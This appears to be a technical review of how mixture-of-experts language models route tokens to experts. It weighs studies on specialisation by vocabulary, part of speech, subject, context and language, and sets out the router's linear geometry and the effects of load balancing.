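An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a router ignores the subject of a text and sends one expert 90% of all "=" and newline tokens and 5% of all other tokens. Suppose also that "=" and newlines make up 20% of the tokens in a program but only 2% of those in a news article.

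| | Program, 1,000 tokens | News article, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "=" and newline tokens | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, sent to the expert (90%) | 180 | 18 |
| Other tokens | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, sent to the expert (5%) | 40 | 49 |
| Expert's share of the whole text | 22.0% | 6.7% |

An "=" has the same 90% chance of reaching the expert in the program as in the other text. But the expert receives more than three times as large a share of the program's tokens, so a chart of experts by subject would make it look like a code specialist.

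The same problem affects every count by subject, because subjects differ in the words they use. Comparing one token at a time across subjects works better. If the expert received 90% of the "=" tokens in programs but only 50% of those in news articles, the vocabulary entry alone could not explain the routing.

### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais tested whether experts specialize by part of speech in six models in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024). They used 5,000 English sentences with each word labeled by part of speech. For each part of speech, they calculated the share of tokens in a layer that went to the k experts receiving the most, where k is the number of experts the model picks per token. The table gives this share averaged over all layers and 13 parts of speech. Its last column shows how often a small neural network correctly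 predicted a token's part of speech from its expert path alone.

| Model | Experts picked per token | Share handled by the top k | Share if evenly spread | Part of speech predicted from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
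| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

Some layers go much further than the averages. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, the top two experts handled 85% of the punctuation.

An even spread is an easy baseline to beat, because the calculation picks the top experts after the counts are in, and an expert that received many tokens of every kind would rank high for every part of speech. Antoine and colleagues also made a comparison that a high token count alone can't affect. They measured the KL divergence between each expert's mix of parts of speech and the mix in the whole set of sentences, which would be zero if the expert received a representative sample. The average ranged from 0.21 in DBRX to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE. The experts receive different mixes, although Antoine and colleagues caution that it is hard to say what counts as a large divergence.

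Always guessing a word's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, which is more accurate than the predictions from any of the six models' expert paths. Those predictions are still impressive because the network making them is not given the words, but a path that only narrowed down the word could produce the same accuracy. A better test would focus on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, and check whether the path changes with the part of speech.

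### Position in the text

A token's position in the sequence may also affect its route. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, trained a linear classifier, about as simple as the router itself, to predict each token's position in a 256-token sequence from the hidden states that enter OLMoE's first router. The classifier placed tokens in the correct half of the sequence 91.7% of the time and in the correct quarter 75.9% of the time. It predicted the exact position 3.6% of the time, against 0.4% by chance. Its accuracy in separating odd positions from even ones was 49.9%, no better than chance.

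So the router could use approximate position. The classifier doesn't show whether it does, because it worked from the hidden states and not from the router's choices. The paper's own counts give only weak support. In its plots of how often OLMoE's experts ran at each position, the rates fluctuated around a steady average. It also reports that the same expert tends to run for longer stretches of text than random choice would produce. That agrees with the Mixtral figures, but neighbouring tokens share a subject as well as a location, so subject could also explain it. In OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues did see some experts run more often at certain positions.

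Bershatsky and Oseledets also examined released versions of the Switch Transformer with 8 and 16 experts. In these models, a few experts received far more tokens than the rest over long stretches. They suspect this happens because the model picks only one expert per token, but they say a bug in the software library could be responsible.

### Evidence for subject experts

The clearest evidence from token counts that experts specialise by subject comes from OLMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the share of each source's tokens that reached each expert. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers, and many others received far more or far less than 12.5% of the tokens from particular sources. The shares were much more even on C4, a general web crawl. The same measurement on Mixtral gave shares close to 25% at every layer and for every source, which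 confirms Jiang and colleagues' finding.

Vocabulary alone can hardly explain the arXiv expert. It receives nearly every token in these papers, so it must receive nearly every "the" and every comma. If it received those tokens at the same rate everywhere, its share of tokens on ordinary web pages would also be far above chance. The surrounding text very probably affects the routing too.

Most of the other patterns are consistent with routing by vocabulary. At layer 7, the highest-scoring expert was expert 43 for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq", expert 7 for 98% of "Jesus" and expert 3 for 91% of "brother". Some tokens reached 100%, but that may reflect as few as ten occurrences, the minimum for inclusion. Expert 3 was also among the most active experts on books, where words for family members are common, while an expert for units of measurement was rarely active on books. Muennighoff and colleagues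 conclude that specialization by subject and specialization by vocabulary are closely linked.

They also found that routing in later layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it was reading. In "The capital of France is", the late-layer experts in the row for "is" may therefore reflect "Paris" more than "is". An investigator who sorted the log only by input tokens would miss this.

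A different router can also produce subject experts. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts each. In the model with a standard top-k router, most experts received roughly equal shares of every source. The other model's router uses ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, so the number of active experts can vary. In that model's middle layer, one expert received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, the code site GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange, but a much smaller share of other sources. All three sources contain a lot of code or mathematical notation, so the example with "=" also applies here.

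Do, Le and Tran went beyond counting in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026). They took mathematics questions from a benchmark and estimated which tokens mattered most to the model's predictions. They then gave each expert a score:

score = (share of mathematics tokens that reach the expert) × (fraction of the expert's tokens that matter − fraction that do not)

Ten models, with between 3.8 billion and 120 billion parameters, all did better on the mathematics questions when the routing weight of the single highest-scoring expert was tripled. The gains ranged from 3% to 45%.

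This is evidence that some experts are useful for mathematics. Token counts can't provide this evidence. It is weaker evidence that those experts are specific to mathematics, because the score is calculated only from mathematics tokens. Suppose an expert handles 40% of mathematics tokens, and 60% of the tokens it handles matter. Its score is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08. The score would be the same if the expert also handled 40% of the tokens in legal questions.

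### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over the questions and took the k experts with the highest averages. They then compared domains using the Jaccard index:

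Jaccard index = experts in both sets ÷ experts in at least one set

Two domains that share seven of their eight top experts have an index of 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. Two random sets of eight experts out of 64 would typically share only one, for an index of about 0.07.

Wang and colleagues call the core of this overlap a standing committee, a group of two to five experts per layer that rank near the top in almost every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts accounted for 70.5% of the total routing probability. The router sent words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" to committee members across domains, and spread technical terms over many other experts.

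By default, the team measured routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If these prompts did, a router that responded to vocabulary would pick similar experts for every domain, and the prompt format would cause part of the overlap.

The concentration also cannot describe all of a model's traffic. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE used its experts fairly evenly on general web text. The two results are compatible because a layer can send each kind of token to a few experts while spreading its total traffic evenly. Measurements at one position in the prompt may capture only one kind of token.

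The committee's membership also depends on how many experts the model picks per token. When Wang and colleagues had OLMoE pick six experts per token instead of eight and identified the committee again, only 39% of the original members remained. With four experts per token, 17% remained.

Suppressing the committee's experts in any one of the three layers that Wang and colleagues highlight cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and more than a third of questions then got no answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing other equally busy experts, so the damage might be similar for any heavily used group.

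### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement must come from the measures, because a single model, OLMoE, has both an expert that receives nearly all arXiv text and a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain. At least three differences in the models' design and training also seem to matter.

The number of experts is one factor in how much they specialize. With only eight, each has to handle a wide mix of tokens, so it has less room to specialize. In the part-of-speech study, the top experts' share was twice the even share in Mixtral and nearly six times in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 routed experts. Part of that gap arises because a share can't exceed 100%, which limits the ratio to 4 in Mixtral and 15 in Qwen1.5-MoE. But *ReMoE* shows that eight experts are enough for large differences between sources if the router works differently.

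How a model's experts were initialized may also affect whether routing follows vocabulary. Xue and colleagues found routing by vocabulary in their own models and in DeepSeekMoE, but not in Mixtral. They and Muennighoff's team both hypothesize that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of an ordinary model, Mistral 7B. Experts that start as copies may never become very different from one another. Both teams rely on an outside analyst, Tianle Cai, for this account of Mixtral's origins.

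*Nexus* (2024) describes the reverse case, in which developers first trained separate ordinary models on different subjects and then turned their feed-forward networks into the experts of one model. After further training, the expert from each subject's model still received the largest share of that subject's tokens. An expert for code, added later, also specialized in its subject. So a division by subject can survive further training, at least when developers build it in from the start.

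The third feature is the set of tokens over which training balances the load. In *ST-MoE*, this was a group of usually two to four sequences. Suppose a layer has 32 experts, one per token, and a router that reserves four of them for each language. A group with one French and one Japanese sequence of equal length would use only eight experts, each for an eighth of the tokens. The penalty from *Switch Transformers* would be

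α · 32 · (8 × 1/8 × 1/8) = 4α

which is four times the minimum. If the group contained equal amounts of eight languages, all 32 experts would be equally busy and the penalty would be at its minimum, α, with exactly the same division by language. Balancing over small groups therefore discourages experts for languages, even when such experts would be evenly used over the whole of training. Zoph and colleagues gave this as the likely reason why they found none. They tried balancing over all groups together, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse.

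*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applies the same argument to subject matter. Most texts stick to one subject, so a small batch covers only a few subjects, and the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject's tokens over all the experts.

The same mechanism may explain conflicting findings about languages. Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE did divide languages among experts. In translations of the same talks into 12 languages, both written forms of Chinese went largely to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14. Different languages mostly use different vocabulary entries, so routing by vocabulary would separate them. But the OpenMoE models had seen little text in languages other than English, so the balancing penalty had few chances to spread such text across experts. Consistent with this, many tokens in the multilingual test exceeded their experts'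 capacity, especially towards the end of a text.

A list of the tokens an expert receives most often does not show what share of each token's occurrences reach that expert. The newline is among the ten most frequent tokens for several of OpenMoE's experts, but it is so common in text that an expert can receive many newlines without receiving an unusual share of them. Muennighoff and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing an expert's count for each token by the token's total number of occurrences.

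Counts by subject can also miss real specialization. An expert might take "Sunday" from news stories and "GHz" from technical articles. If the two are about equally frequent, the expert receives the same share of both subjects and appears to have no speciality. Lasy and colleagues, who studied OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, argue that this is normal because each expert handles a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated features. To test this, they described in words the features that best predict each expert's selection and checked how similar those descriptions were. They also found that routing across subsets of the Pile stayed close to each subset's share of the whole, much as Jiang and colleagues had found for Mixtral. Even counts across subjects can therefore mean that the experts are interchangeable or that each has several specialities.

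### From many tokens to one

Even a strong statistical pattern is weak evidence about a single log entry. Suppose that expert 17 in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the chance rate is 6.25%, receives 60% of country names and 6% of other tokens. Most researchers would call it a country expert, because it receives country names at nearly ten times the chance rate. If one token in 200 is a country name, then 10,000 tokens of text include 50 country names and 9,950 other tokens. Expert 17 receives 30 of the country names and 597 of the other tokens.

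30 ÷ (30 + 597) = 4.8%

Someone who saw only the number 17 in the log and concluded that the token was a country name would be wrong about 95% of the time.

In the request about France, the token is already known, so this mistake can't arise, but the reason for the choice is still unknown. Counting only the occurrences of "France" would show how often the word goes to expert 17, but not whether the word itself or the text before it, such as "capital", raised the expert's score in this sentence. Testing that requires keeping the token the same, changing the text before it, and checking whether the expert changes.

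## Changing the context and watching the routing change

A researcher can separate the effect of the word "France" from that of its context by running "The capital of France is" and "The climate of France is" through the same model and comparing the two rows for "France". The token and its position are the same, so any difference beyond rounding noise must come from the earlier words. Several teams have made larger comparisons of this kind, using the same word with different meanings, or expressing the same meaning or problem in different words.

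### One word in two senses

*Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) used Words in Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as "bank" in sentences about rivers and money. The team asked each model to define the word as used in each sentence, and supplied the start of the model's reasoning so that it went straight to the word's meaning. For about 1,000 pairs, they counted how many experts the two runs had in common at each layer.

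To correct for chance, they used a score of the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

If a model picks k of N experts at random in each of two runs, the runs share k²/N experts on average. That is 0.5 experts in Mixtral, which picks 2 of 8, and 0.25 in DeepSeek-R1, which picks 8 of 256. The score corrects for this chance overlap, so 0 means the runs share as many experts as expected by chance and 1 means they use the same experts. When two runs share half their experts, the score is (1 − 0.5) ÷ (2 − 0.5) = 0.33 in Mixtral and (4 − 0.25) ÷ (8 − 0.25) = 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1.

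Pairs with the same sense had higher scores in all three models tested, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. The t statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) was 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral 8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral 8x7B. Gaps this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

Those figures show that the effect is real, but not that it is large. If the 1,000 pairs were split evenly between same-sense and different-sense, the gap in average overlap was about 0.77 standard deviations in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.49 in Mixtral 8x7B. If the scores were also roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen same-sense pair would have higher overlap than a randomly chosen different-sense pair about 71% of the time in DeepSeek-R1 and 64% in Mixtral 8x7B, compared with 50% by chance. Someone with two log entries for "bank" could guess a little better than chance whether the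 word had the same sense in both.

The Mixtral result is still striking, because Jiang and colleagues had found that each of its experts receives almost the same share of the tokens from every subject. Holding the word fixed showed an effect of context that did not appear in their counts by subject.

It is less clear that the sense of the word causes the difference. Two sentences about river banks are also more likely to share words such as "water", and attention carries information about those words to "bank". The request for a definition also makes the model work out the sense more fully than ordinary text may require, and the routing may partly reflect the definition the model is about to write.

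The same team's later version, *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, adds a test that keeps the context and replaces the word with one of either similar or dissimilar meaning. The team again found statistically significant evidence that routing depends on meaning. Both replacements change the token, so a new token alone can't explain a difference between them. However, words with similar meanings may start out with similar vectors, so a router that ignored context could pass this test, though not the WiC test, where the word stays the same.

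*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) also uses "bank" as an example. It compares the word's routing in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" in a small research model of about 80 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 experts and routes a token three times, to four experts each time. The Jaccard index of the two sets of experts was 14.3% for the first two routings and 33.3% for the third. For sets of equal size, this means that they shared a quarter of their experts in the first two routings and half in the third.

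Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasize how much the routes differ. But the overlap is also evidence that the word itself still influences the route, because two random choices of four experts from 1,024 would almost never share even one. The shared experts mostly dealt with function words and other grammar. This example illustrates the effect with one pair of phrases in one small model, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

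### Word pairs that people had rated

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, 2024) compared routing with human judgments of word similarity. They used versions of the Switch Transformer with 8 to 128 experts per layer and several sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. For each pair, they calculated how similar the router's probabilities were for the two words. They then measured how well these similarities agreed with the ratings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

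For words in isolation, routing correlated more strongly with ratings of loose association than with ratings of strict similarity in meaning. The average correlations were 0.31 for association and 0.19 for similarity in the encoder, and 0.14 and 0.12 in the decoder.

To measure the effect of context, the researchers used a dataset in which people had rated each pair of words as used in particular passages. If the router uses context, its agreement with these ratings should improve when it processes the passages as well as the words.

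| Experts per layer | Encoder, words alone | Encoder, with context | Decoder, words alone | Decoder, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.244 | 0.318 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| 16 | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| 32 | 0.387 | 0.463 | 0.300 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.256 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.376 |
| 128 | 0.150 | 0.308 | 0.138 | 0.256 |
| Average | 0.277 | 0.379 | 0.214 | 0.230 |

Context improved the agreement in every encoder. In the decoders, it made almost no difference with 8 or 16 experts, halved the correlation with 32, and clearly raised it with 64 and 128. The erratic decoder results make it hard to say much about current language models, most of which have only a decoder. Those models also learn a different task from the Switch Transformer, which learned to fill gaps in text.

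Arnold and colleagues also used WiC. In the encoder, the difference between same-sense and different-sense pairs grew through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then shrank slightly. In the decoder, it was much smaller and roughly constant across layers. Many pairs with different senses still had very similar routing.

Olson and colleagues suggested that routing by meaning emerges with scale, but acknowledged that DeepSeek-R1 differs from Mixtral in its number of experts and its training as well as its size. The table helps with this open question because the Switch models are one family with different numbers of experts. In the encoder, context added 0.06 to 0.08 to the correlation in models with up to 32 experts, 0.14 with 64 experts and 0.16 with 128. This fits the idea that context can affect routing more when there are more experts, although the models with more experts are also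 larger overall.

Arnold and colleagues compared the probabilities for all the experts. A routing log omits these, so someone working from logs alone should expect to see less of the effect.

### The same meaning in different languages

Translation allows the opposite experiment, in which almost every token changes but the meaning stays the same. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran passages in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens, then measured how far each translation's average diverged from that of the English original.

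Routing for English text and its Chinese translation diverged a lot in the first and last layers and much less in between. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared English, Chinese and Arabic. If routing depended only on the token, the divergence should be high at every layer, so the middle layers seem to route by something that a text and its translation share.

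Routing for another language comes close to routing for English only when the model understands that language. The models perform close to chance on reading questions in Bambara, a West African language, and their routing for Bambara stayed far from English throughout. OLMoE, trained on English, showed the pattern clearly only for French and Chinese, which it can partly process. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between how far a language's routing diverged from English and the model's accuracy in that language was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. The models also route related languages similarly, which accounts for a small part of these correlations.

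Bandarkar and colleagues also compared English texts on different subjects. The routing of mathematical and medical texts differed most from that of general English in the middle layers, though by less than routing differed between languages. These are also the layers where translations are routed most alike and where WiC's word senses separate most clearly. A log entry from a middle layer is therefore probably better evidence about meaning than one from the first or last few layers.

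### How much routing by token is left

Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE sends a given token to the same few experts in almost any context. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-20b by placing the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding. The two occurrences used largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence placed in an everyday context and a medical one. These results seem to contradict the OpenMoE finding.

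One would expect this progression, because the hidden state is still close to the token's own vector at the first layer, and attention mixes in more of the surrounding text with each later layer. A claim that routing follows token identity may therefore be nearly true of early layers and increasingly false of later ones.

Zhou and colleagues made a larger comparison, looking at the individual units inside experts, called neurons. They took texts of nine kinds, including code, mathematics and Chinese, and identified the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each kind. Two samples of the same kind of text shared far more of these neurons than samples of different kinds. They then repeated the analysis using only tokens that appeared in every sample, so that vocabulary could not explain the difference. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, depending on the model, but they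 made up 9% to 16% of the text.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, samples of the same kind shared 66% of their top neurons and samples of different kinds shared 16%, a gap of 50 points. On the common tokens alone, the figures were 72% and 29%, a gap of 43 points. Across six models, 74% to 91% of the gap remained. Shared vocabulary explains some of the overlap between subjects, and context explains most of the difference. But these figures are for neurons. A neuron can contribute more because the router picked its expert more often or because the neuron responded more strongly once the expert ran, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a log of expert numbers.

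Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that OpenMoE behaved differently because it had too little training. An earlier test by Xue and colleagues gives this some indirect support. OpenMoE scored 49.8% on WiC, posed as a yes-or-no question, where guessing would score 50%. A model that can't tell two senses of a word apart is unlikely to route them differently. But the two ordinary models in the same comparison scored 50.0% and 50.1%, one of them after nearly three times as much training text, so OpenMoE's low score may be due to how the question was posed.

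Other evidence counts against the suggestion. OpenMoE's routing depends strongly on the token, as DeepSeekMoE's does, and this dependence showed no sign of weakening from one checkpoint to the next. The way Xue and colleagues measured it may explain part of the disagreement. They plotted the experts that a token used across all its contexts, mostly at a single layer. If "ed" always goes to two of the same four experts, the plot shows a strong preference for those four, even if the context determines which two are used. Running the WiC comparison on OpenMoE's checkpoints would help settle the matter.

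The experiments rule out the claim that the token alone determines the route, at least in the models these teams tested. The token may still narrow the choice to a few experts, with the context determining which of them are used.

### One mathematics problem, many solutions

If meaning affects routing, we might expect two solutions to the same problem to use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with 30 questions from a February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition, and solutions written by 60 reasoning models. They compared the experts that the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that together handled 80% of the traffic, and compared sets using the Jaccard index.

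Routing overlapped by about 60% when different models wrote solutions to the same question, and by about the same amount when one model wrote solutions to different questions. It overlapped much more when one model solved the same question repeatedly. So changing the model that wrote the solution affected the routing about as much as changing the question did.

The 60% alone is not evidence of much similarity. A solution that used all experts equally would need 80% of them to cover 80% of the traffic, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.64 ÷ 0.96, or 67%. Real traffic is less even, which lowers the overlap expected by chance by an unknown amount, so the figures can only be used to compare the conditions with one another.

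The result also doesn't show that routing ignores content. All 30 questions are mathematics, so the comparison can't detect experts that respond to mathematics in general. Models also differ in their phrasing, notation and habits of checking their work. Routing by token would produce much the same result, because answers that solve the same problem in different words contain different tokens. The result is mainly a reason not to treat a set of experts as the signature of a problem. An investigator who finds that two answers used different experts can't conclude that they address different questions.

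### From the prompt to the answer

Many routing studies, including the translation experiment, only record routing while the model reads existing text. Their results may not apply to answers if a model uses different experts when it writes than when it reads.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, a model tuned to follow instructions, pairs of similar requests. One pair was about different concepts in the same style, another was about the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third was for solutions to competition problems in different languages. They compared the two requests' expert counts over the prompt and then as the answer grew. All the pairs had nearly identical routing during the prompt. After that, some stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and the prompt's routing did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

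A much larger measurement seems to conflict with this. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which experts a request would need, to group similar requests on the same machine. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on two collections, one of tasks in code, mathematics, medicine and law and the other of real conversations in many languages. For each of 1,000 requests per model and collection, they correlated how often each expert ran during the prompt with how often it ran during the answer. The average correlation was 0.69, but it fell to 0.18 when they paired prompts with the answers to other requests. *DAOP* (2025) had also reported that prompts and their answers use similar experts.

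The two findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of requests. Choi and colleagues' requests range from Python to law and from English to Russian, and a prompt about law usually leads to an answer about law. The paired prompts given to Ling-mini were similar, and their answers differed because of a few words of instruction. A prompt's routing can therefore indicate the general kind of text that will follow without indicating how the answers to similar prompts will differ.

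Even at the higher correlation of 0.69, the prompt's expert counts account for a little under half of the variation in the answer's counts (0.69² = 0.48). That is enough for assigning requests to machines, where a wrong prediction only reduces speed somewhat, but not for establishing which experts ran while the model wrote a particular sentence.

A log used as evidence about an answer therefore has to cover the whole answer. In the request about France, the prompt accounts for only 5 of the 54 rows. The prompt's share can be even smaller in a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it replies, and an investigator who kept only the prompt's array would lose most of the relevant record.

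### Unrelated prompts that use the same late experts

In some models, the experts that process a prompt in the last layers hardly depend on the prompt. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, and a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The model used practically the same experts for both texts in the late layers. As it wrote its answer to the question, it used experts increasingly different from those for the passage.

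The researchers then tested whether the model could do without the experts that the prompts didn't use. They ran one handwritten paragraph through the model, kept the 12 experts it used most in each of the last few layers, and removed the other 20. They measured the damage by the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Removing those experts from the last two layers raised this by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics. If the starting value were 2.0, a 10% rise would lower the typical probability from about 13.5% to 11.1%.

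When the test text included answers as well as prompts, the same removal raised the negative log-likelihood substantially, whether gpt-oss-20b had written the answers or they came from elsewhere. Someone who had looked only at prompts would have concluded that most of the experts in these layers did nothing useful, although the model depended on them for the answers.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think the cause is that gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with a marker for its reasoning section and then a phrase such as "We need to". If the late layers mainly prepare the next output, and the output always begins the same way, their hidden states will be alike for all prompts and the routers will pick the same experts. Two checks fit this explanation. Removing the standard formatting around the prompt weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed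 nothing comparable. In other models, repeating the input up to 12 times also made the hidden states of unrelated texts more alike.

The last layer's experts can't affect the answer through any prompt token except the final one, which is another reason to discount that layer's entries for a prompt. A later token can receive information from an earlier one only through attention, and no attention step follows the last layer's experts. The log doesn't distinguish the entries that can't affect the answer from the others.

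### When routing changes and the answer doesn't

Apart from the removal of experts from gpt-oss-20b, all of these experiments change the text and observe the routing. They can support a claim about why the router chose certain experts, but they can't show that the choice affected the model's answer. When "bank" moves from a sentence about rivers to one about money, attention changes the word's hidden state. The router uses that hidden state to pick other experts, but the changed hidden state also passes directly to the next layers. The answer may change for that reason alone, and might have changed in the same way if the original experts had run.

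Unchanged routing does not prove that the computation is unchanged, because an expert that receives a different hidden state generally produces a different vector. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe their route comparisons as correlational and then alter the experts directly. An equivalent test for "bank" would be to keep the sentence about money, force the model to route "bank" to the experts it used in the sentence about rivers, and see whether the next word it predicts changes.

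## What information the router can use

Context can change a token's routing only by changing the token's hidden state, which the router multiplies by a fixed matrix. Anyone who has the matrix can therefore work out which changes in a hidden state could affect the choice of experts.

The matrix has one row per expert, and each row is as long as the hidden state. An expert's score is the dot product of its row and the hidden state, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. This makes the router a linear map, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

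R·x − R·x′ = R·(x − x′)

The argument has exceptions. The hash layers of *DeepSeek-V4* do not use the hidden state. In the model's other layers, each score also passes through the square root of a softplus. This function is increasing, so it preserves the order of the experts, but the balancing biases added afterward may change that order.

### Similar hidden states, similar scores

No matrix can stretch a vector by more than some maximum factor. If a router's maximum is 3 and two hidden states are 0.1 apart, their lists of scores are at most 0.3 apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick sharpen this in their Proposition 1, which takes into account where a model's hidden states actually lie:

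1. Take the difference between two hidden states, x − x′.
2. Find the r main directions of the model's hidden states, and split the difference into a part along those directions and a remainder.
3. Apply the router to both parts. The difference in scores can't be longer than the two results added together.
4. The first result can't be longer than the first part times the router's maximum stretch within the main directions.

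‖R·x − R·x′‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

Here Π keeps the main directions and I − Π keeps the remainder. Double bars denote the length of a vector or, for the matrix RΠ, the most it can stretch a vector. If hidden states lie mostly along the main directions, the last term is small, so two tokens that are close along those directions must get similar scores.

The proposition shows that similar hidden states are sufficient for similar expert use. The paper's abstract also calls them necessary, but the proposition doesn't show this, and the paper's own data contradict it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with close hidden states had close scores, but some pairs with distant hidden states had scores that were just as close.

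For example, suppose a router has two experts and hidden states of two numbers. Expert A's row is (1, 2), expert B's row is (−1, −2), and the router picks the expert with the higher score.

| Hidden state | Score of A | Score of B | Expert picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 10 | −10 | A |
| (0, 5) | 10 | −10 | A |
| (2, −0.9) | 0.2 | −0.2 | A |
| (2, −1.1) | −0.2 | 0.2 | B |

The first two hidden states are about 4.5 apart and get identical scores. The last two are 0.2 apart and get similar scores, as Proposition 1 requires, but they go to different experts, so similar scores don't guarantee the same log entry.

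*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. At (4, 3) the gap is 20, so each score could move by almost 10 without changing the selection. At (2, −0.9) the gap is 0.4, so a change of 0.2 in both scores can be enough to swap the experts.

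The lower ranks in a log entry are probably less stable. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the minor directions from hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048 directions, and recomputed the scores. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of those changes only reorder experts that the router selects anyway.

### What load balancing makes the router ignore

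Proposition 2 concerns whatever all tokens at a layer have in common. It models each hidden state as x = μ + ξ, where μ is the same for every token and ξ is the token's own part, which averages to zero. It uses a simplified balancing penalty, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even 1/n each. It also assumes that all scores are close to zero, where a softmax is nearly linear. The average probability of expert i is then approximately

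1/n + (1/n) · (expert i's score for μ − the average expert's score for μ)

Suppose there are four experts, and μ adds 0.2 to expert 1's score and nothing to the others. The average addition is 0.05, so expert 1 gets an average probability of about 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.29, and the others get about 0.24 each. The tokens' own parts cancel out of the average, so they can't correct this imbalance. Under these assumptions, the penalty disappears only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, and then μ doesn't affect the selection.

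The proof covers a router trained only for balance. Real training also rewards good predictions, and real scores needn't be small, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect routers to give the shared direction little weight, but not zero. They found this in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty. The model's hidden states grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores don't, because the router responds only weakly to the shared direction.

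The effect was absent in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which don't use that penalty. The penalty may cause the effect, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. Both models also used the Muon optimizer instead of AdamW, and in Trinity Mini the hidden states didn't become more similar with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

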